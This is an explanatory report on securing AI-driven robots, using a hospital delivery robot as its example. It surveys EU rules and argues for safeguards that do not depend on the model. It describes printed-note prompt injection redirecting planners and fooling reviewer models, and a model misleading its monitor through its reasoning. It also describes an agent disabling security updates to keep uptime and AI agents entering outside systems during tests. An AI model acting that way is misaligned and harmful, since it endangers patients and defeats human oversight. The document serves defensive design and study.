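Medical devices did not move, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry, complains that device makers still face overlapping duties under medical device law and the AI Act. A robot that only carries medicine is probably not a medical device, but one that helps treat patients could be.

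### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with software or digital hardware that connect to other devices or networks. Its obligations fall mainly on manufacturers. It does not apply to medical devices, which have their own rules.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use a single platform to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025). The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty also covers products already on the market. If criminals exploited the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's G1 to attack robots in Europe, Unitree would have to report it. A researcher's demonstration on his own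 robot would not trigger the duty, because nobody attacked an owner.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also protect products against unauthorised access and unauthorised changes to software and commands, and provide security updates. Robots that all accept the same factory password would probably not meet these duties.

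Some radio equipment already has to meet EU security rules. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) explains that these rules have covered personal data, privacy and fraud protection since August 2025, and that the EU plans to repeal them because the Cyber Resilience Act covers the same issues. The rules matter for a hospital robot's cameras, which machine-safety standards largely do not cover.

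The Cyber Resilience Act has no rule on whether a learned component may perform a safety function. The differences between the instruments are easiest to compare in a table:

| Instrument | Layer | Whom it binds, and from when | Learned component in a safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, their safety functions and installation | Nobody by itself; published February 2025 | No separate clause in Part 1 |
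| IEC TS 63074 | Security of the safety controller | Nobody by itself; published February 2023 | No separate clause |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI inside or beside a safety function | Nobody; published January 2024 | Possible, with methods but no requirements |
| Machinery Regulation | The machine, its controls and its safety functions | Manufacturers, importers and distributors; 20 January 2027 | Allowed, with outside assessment if "self-evolving" |
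| AI requirements added by the Omnibus | High-risk AI in machines | Mainly manufacturers; by 2 August 2028 | Allowed, under the added requirements |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software, connections and updates | Mainly manufacturers; reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 | No rule |

### Does any of them require a hijacking test?

None of these standards or laws explicitly requires a manufacturer to test a robot's policy against instruction hijacking. Machine-safety rules focus on the safety controller, and security rules focus on the product's software and connections. A printed note can redirect the robot without tampering with any of these. A model that obeys strangers' notes arguably has a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Act's main duties were written for software flaws and unauthorised access.

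The Machinery Regulation comes closest, requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Published experiments with printed notes make such an attempt foreseeable, so a manufacturer should consider a note that makes the arm swing at someone. But the manufacturer can address that danger by fitting a protective stop, without testing how the policy responds to notes.

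A note that sends medicine to the wrong patient is a harder case. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which could include the wrong antibiotic, but its detailed requirements mostly concern dangers from the machine itself. Another clause forbids actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and an authorization gate would be a natural way to comply. But the clause covers only control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic, so a VLA with frozen weights may not be covered. A manufacturer could also define the task as broadly as "deliver medicine within the hospital", and a delivery to the wrong ward would still fit that definition.

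The AI Act is more specific about attacks on models. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Commission must reflect this article when it adds to the Machinery Regulation, which could create the first explicit duty of this kind for robots, provided the policy counts as high-risk. The AI Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. That duty falls on the model's developer and concerns large-scale risks, so meeting it doesn't show how a particular robot responds to a note beside a lift.

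Manufacturers still have a reason to run such tests now. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that risk assessments must rely on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear, and that manufacturers should also take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. That state of science includes experiments in which printed notes redirected a robot's planner. If a note later caused an injury, a manufacturer that had never tested its own robot with one would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

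## Which safeguards must not depend on the model behaving well?

Laws and standards mostly leave manufacturers to decide which of a robot's safeguards may rely on its learned policy. Four questions help with that decision:

1. Can the input that misled the model also mislead the safeguard?
2. Can the model, or anyone who controls its computer, change the safeguard?
3. Do the model and the safeguard share sensors, power or an update path?
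4. Does the safeguard reach a safe state when the model is wrong or silent?

Each question corresponds to a failure that has already happened. Printed notes fooled both a planner and the model that checked its plan. The Triton attackers rewrote a safety controller's logic. Stuxnet gave the same false recording to both the protection system and the operators, and Uber's test car had no automatic braking when its software reacted too late.

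A safeguard is independent if an input that misleads the model can't also mislead it, the model's computer can't change it, and it reaches a safe state without the model's help. Whether it can share a part with the model depends on what happens when that part fails. The hospital robot's safety controller can run on the same battery as the model, because springs close the brakes when the battery fails. It should not use the model's cameras to measure distance, because one dirty lens could then hide a person from both.

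Engineers should answer these questions by testing the finished robot rather than relying on its design drawings. For example, they can log in to the model's computer with full administrator rights and try to raise the arm's speed limit.

### The model's computer as a possible intruder

A robot's main computer deserves less trust if it runs a language model, although network designers tend to trust it because it has to command the motors. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the British cybersecurity agency NCSC, David C explains the problem by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to break into websites by typing database commands into forms. Developers solved this by sending the command and the form entry separately, so that the database never runs an entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because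 it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove this weakness.

He therefore advises designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In the hospital robot's case, an attacker using the model's computer could drive the wheels and move the arm, because the model has to do both. Whether the attacker could also mute the scanner, look up other patients' medicines or install software depends on what else that computer can access.

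*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, describes a compromised AI agent as an insider threat. The agent already has legitimate access, which an attacker can use to disable defenses while the agent appears to work normally. A model may also overstep without an attacker. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned.

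The danger depends partly on the kind of model. A VLA that outputs only joint angles can't type a password, but a planner that writes code or uses network tools might. Either could also run on a computer that somebody has broken into, as researchers did with Unitree's G1. The same restrictions limit the damage in both cases, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the model or an intruder is responsible.

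On the hospital robot, the model's computer should have its own network zone. The gateway should let sensor readings in and motion requests and status messages out, and block everything else, including any connection to the safety controller's settings. ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs. CISA and its partners want logs to record an AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can tell whether the planner or a technician requested a change.

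Researchers have paid little attention to this boundary. Of the 61 defenses that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 46 cover actions, code and tools, while only two cover middleware, networks and outside services.

### Nine safeguards on the hospital robot

The table applies the four questions to nine safeguards, assuming a careful design. Where common designs fall short, it says what to avoid.

| Safeguard | Can the same input mislead it? | Can the model's computer change it? | What does it share with the model? | What happens when the model is wrong or silent? | Independent of the model? |
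|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No, a person decides | No, if the button's wires bypass that computer | Battery | The robot stops when someone presses the button | Must be |
| Speed and force limits | No | No, if the settings are locked | Battery, often joint encoders | The robot stops at the limit | Must be |
| Separation monitoring | Not a note or a spoken order | No, if the settings are locked | Battery, sometimes the scanner | The robot slows or stops near people | Must be |
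| Safety settings | No, if only an engineer can edit them | It must not be able to | Often a maintenance login | The limits stay as they were | Must be |
| Firmware updates | Yes, if the model chooses when to install them | No, if fixed hardware checks signatures | Often an update server | The robot keeps its last approved version | Must be |
| Credentials | Yes, for any key the model can use | No, if another device issues them | Often one key store | The keys expire | Must be |
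| Task authorization | Not the signed fields | No, if the gate runs elsewhere | Often the map and cameras | The robot waits or asks | Should be, if someone can write the task down |
| Plan review by a model | Often | No, if it runs elsewhere | Often images and training data | The robot waits, if the reviewer notices | Cannot be, fully |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Everything | Nothing happens | Cannot be |

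### Safeguards that must be independent

The emergency stop has to work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. It doesn't depend on the model, because a person decides when to use it and a wire carries the signal. A stop button on a touchscreen lacks this independence if the model's computer runs the screen, since a crash or an intruder could disable it. A robot can have such a button for convenience, but it still needs one that cuts the power directly.

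Limits on speed and force must be independent of the model because they prevent injuries that happen too fast for anyone to intervene. This independence is possible because an engineer can write the limits as numbers without knowing the task. If the motion controller and the speed limit relied on the same joint encoder and it stuck, a fast-moving joint would appear to be standing still, so the safety controller needs another measurement for comparison.

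Separation monitoring belongs in this group for the same reasons. The scanner measures distance and doesn't process language, so forged orders and printed notes don't affect it. The planner may also use the scanner's readings, as long as the safety controller receives them directly and the planner gets a copy. If the planner's software relayed the readings to the safety controller instead, the stop would depend on the model's computer.

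These limits work only if nobody tampers with the safety settings, which the default password on MiR's safety controller made possible. According to the manufacturer's own notice, *PSA-007*, an attacker needed access to the robot's internal network to use the password, but another flaw could open that network through the robot's own Wi-Fi. According to the American vulnerability database NVD, the robot would still navigate normally after tampering, so staff would be unlikely to notice before an accident. An attacker could also alter the laser scanner's configuration.

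MiR has given every robot shipped since June 2020 its own safety controller password, which it supplies on a printed sheet. Printing the password is a good choice because no program on the robot can read the sheet. A physical switch would add protection if somebody checked its position, which nobody did at the Saudi plant.

Firmware updates must not depend on the model, because an update can replace any safeguard that runs as software. The model should not choose when to install them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that must maximize uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A robot scored on deliveries per hour would have a similar reason to postpone updates. The manufacturer should also sign updates for the model and the safety controller with different keys. It may release a new model every month, and if one key covered both, anyone who stole it from the model team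 could also replace the safety controller's program.

Credentials give access to the other safeguards. If the model's computer stores a technician's login, a hijacked planner might use it, and the log would attribute its actions to the technician. The computer should hold only its own key, which should permit only motion requests. ASD's ACSC warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The hospital robot's permission to open the medicine drawer should therefore expire when the delivery ends.

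### Task authorization, where someone can write the task down

Unlike a speed limit, the right destination changes with each delivery. An authorization gate can therefore be independent of the model only if a person first states the task in terms a program can compare, such as a package number and a room.

David C passes on a rule from two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a language model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. This works for an email assistant, which can lose access to its tools while it reads a stranger's message. It works less well for a robot, whose camera may pick up posters, labels and notes by strangers all day. Under a strict reading of the rule, the hospital robot's planner would never have more privileges than a visitor, so it couldn't order antibiotics.

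The solution is to remove all authority from the planner, as AuthGuard-R does with its signed missions. Chepuri and Srivastava apply this even to a planner that the owner hosts and has trained further. They also make permissions depend on the stage of the task, so an action allowed before pickup can be forbidden after delivery. They keep the authorization gate separate from the safety gate, because a single language model doing both jobs would interpret both the mission and the rule that limits it.

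The nurse should also confirm the delivery on a device that the model's computer can't control, such as the pharmacy's terminal. Suppose she asks for a delivery to room 12 and the model fills in the form. If the model's computer also draws the confirmation screen, an intruder on that computer could display room 12 while she signs for room 14.

In an open-ended job such as tidying a living room, a signed mission can set only the boundaries, and the choices within them depend on the model.

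### Plan review and refusal

A program that recognises bleach in a coffee cup must have learned about bleach, cups and coffee, usually from much the same material as the planner did. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to be independent of the policy, but they admit that this is hard to ensure when the guardrail is itself a large model, and they call for ways to measure the remaining dependence.

Studies of text models have begun to measure how much different models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap when the models are accurate and when they come from the same developer.

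In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two written answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In this test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company did, so using a reviewer model from another company may help less than it seems.

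Leading models' errors correlated far less with those of small open models (0.07 on average) than with those of leading models from other companies (0.42). But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a reviewer that inaccurate would delay many sound deliveries.

A model can also mislead the reviewer that checks it. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed a serious case because the written reasoning it examined led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A reviewer for the hospital robot should therefore receive the plan and the pharmacy's order, but not the planner's arguments. It should be able to stop an action but never to override another safeguard's stop.

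Refusal fails every question in the test because the model itself is the safeguard. Refusal is still worth having, since it may prevent harms that no other layer on the robot can detect, but nobody should count it as a separate layer.

### The hospital robot in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much independence matters. Suppose someone tries once a year to hijack the hospital robot and make its arm strike a person. The planner follows the attacker's instructions with probability 0.3, a reviewing model misses the bad plan with probability 0.1, and the safety function fails to stop the arm with probability 0.001. The calculation is the same as for the refinery heater.

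The reviewer's failure rate of 0.1 would come from tests in which engineers paired bad plans with pictures that contained no misleading note. In a real hijack, the note that misled the planner is also in the reviewer's picture. Suppose the reviewer's failure rate is then 0.8 when the planner fails. Suppose also that the attacker can rewrite the safety settings, so that the safety function always fails.

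| Situation | Calculation | Harms a year | About one harm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.00003 | 33,000 years |
| The reviewer shares the planner's weakness | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.001 | 0.00024 | 4,200 years |
| The attacker can also rewrite the safety settings | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.24 | 4 years |

The shared weakness multiplies the number of harms a year by eight, and the unlocked settings multiply it by another thousand. A robot with locked settings and no reviewer would cause 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 harms a year, 1/800 of the figure in the last row.

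Most people who can tape up a note can't rewrite safety settings. If only one attacker in 100 could, the result would be

0.24 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0026 harms a year

That is still 11 times the figure for locked settings, so a rare ability can dominate the risk.

The 0.8 is pessimistic but not absurd. If two judges each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

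P = p + ρ(1 − p)

The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues compared had an error rate of about 0.08 and an error correlation of 0.56, so when one model errs, the chance that another does too is about 0.6 instead of 0.08. However, they were judging text, and nobody was attacking them. The printed-note experiment is closer to the hospital robot, and its verification step did better, missing at most about 15% of the attacks that had fooled the planner. But the researchers had not designed those notes to fool the verifier. A figure of 0.8 would fit an attacker who had searched for a note that works on both.

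This calculation covers only the harm of the arm hitting someone after a hijack. If the note instead makes the robot deliver antibiotics to the wrong room, there is no blow for the safety function to stop, and the robot makes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 wrong deliveries a year even with locked settings. An authorization gate that failed once in 100 times would cut this to 0.0024 a year.

The sum also leaves out private recordings, medicine that arrives late because someone keeps forcing the robot to stop, and injuries from the stop itself. It omits the model's ordinary mistakes and intruders who send commands straight to the motors. The assumption of one attempt a year is doubtful, because an attacker whose note works will probably use it again. A backdoor in a shared model could affect every robot in a fleet at once.

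### Hazards that only a model can recognise

The independent safeguards take no account of meaning, but some dangers depend almost entirely on it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that some failures can't be defined by a fixed distance. One remedy it considers is to give a vision-language model an image and a rule in ordinary language, and ask whether the robot is breaking the rule. The answers can be used directly as a limit or to train a smaller classifier.

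Independence doesn't rule this out, but it restricts what the model's answer can change. The model may tighten a fixed limit and never loosen it:

v_max = min(v_fixed, v_model)

Suppose the hospital robot's fixed limit is 1.0 m/s, and the model recognises a bowl of hot soup and lowers the limit to 0.3 m/s. If an attacker's note then convinces the model that the bowl is empty, the limit returns to 1.0 m/s but can't go higher. The attack still raises the limit, but by far less than it could if the model alone set it.

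This doesn't help with a knife, which is dangerous at any useful speed. If the model fails to recognise the knife, the other layers will probably miss it too. To avoid that hazard, the hospital can keep the robot out of the kitchen and let it carry only closed boxes. Where such restrictions aren't possible, David C's advice is that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

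### The cost of separate sensors

A certified scanner, a second set of encoders and their wiring raise a robot's price, and technicians have to test them for years afterwards. Manufacturers take this objection seriously. Feng and colleagues describe an industry that focuses on precision and cost and often adds security as an afterthought.

However, much of the independence in the table needs little or no extra hardware. A unique password on a sheet of paper, a separate signing key and a rule in the gateway cost little per robot. In the invented example, locking the settings prevents almost 0.24 harms a year. Giving the reviewer its own sensors, so that it no longer shared the planner's weakness, would prevent 0.00021. Locking the settings is cheaper and prevents more than a thousand times as many harms, so a manufacturer with a small budget should start with that.

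Separation monitoring is harder to provide cheaply. For a small home robot, a certified scanner may cost more than customers will pay. The maker could instead build the robot so light, slow and soft that a collision can't injure anyone, whatever the model does. A robot that has to be heavy and fast still needs the scanner, despite the cost.

### Limits that make the robot too slow

A robot that never exceeds walking pace and stops for every passer-by may be safe and still not worth buying.

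Limits that respond to measurements restrict a robot less than limits that always apply. The hospital robot would take 60 seconds to drive 60 metres at 1.0 m/s, and four minutes at a constant 0.25 m/s. If it slowed to 0.25 m/s only near people, and people were near for 12 of the 60 metres, the trip would take 48 + 48 = 96 seconds. The scanner can trigger the slowdown without any input from the model, so this limit does not depend on the model behaving well.

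Kim and colleagues suggest two further ways to make these safeguards less disruptive. The robot can widen its safety margin only where its perception is uncertain. Developers can also train the policy to stop proposing actions that the later checks would reject, so that the checks interrupt the robot less often while staying just as strict.

For some jobs, no limit makes a robot both useful and safe. A humanoid that has to swing a heavy load quickly through a crowd, for example, needs a barrier around it or a different job. ASD's ACSC recommends AI agents in general only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

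### Will manufacturers neglect the model?

A manufacturer with a good safety controller might decide that the model's mistakes no longer matter. European law may encourage this view, because a strong separate controller can help keep the learned policy from falling under the strictest rules.

The calculation gives one reason not to. The planner's 0.3 appears in every row, so halving it halves the harm in every case, including the wrong deliveries that the safety controller can't prevent. A better model also relies on the other layers less often. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 forced stops, a person is lying below the scanner's beam. With a model that forces ten stops a day, that would happen between three and four times a year. With a model that forces one stop a week, it would happen about once in 19 years.

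Feng and colleagues argue for using aligned models and hardware limits together. Anthropic, a model developer, similarly holds that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that the model should still behave well when the other layers fail.

Manufacturers can measure the model separately from its safeguards to check whether they are neglecting it. In simulation, they can switch off the reviewer, the gate and the safety controller, and record how often the policy would have caused harm. On working robots, they can count how often each safeguard is triggered. If an update raises either number, the model has become worse, even if nobody has been hurt.
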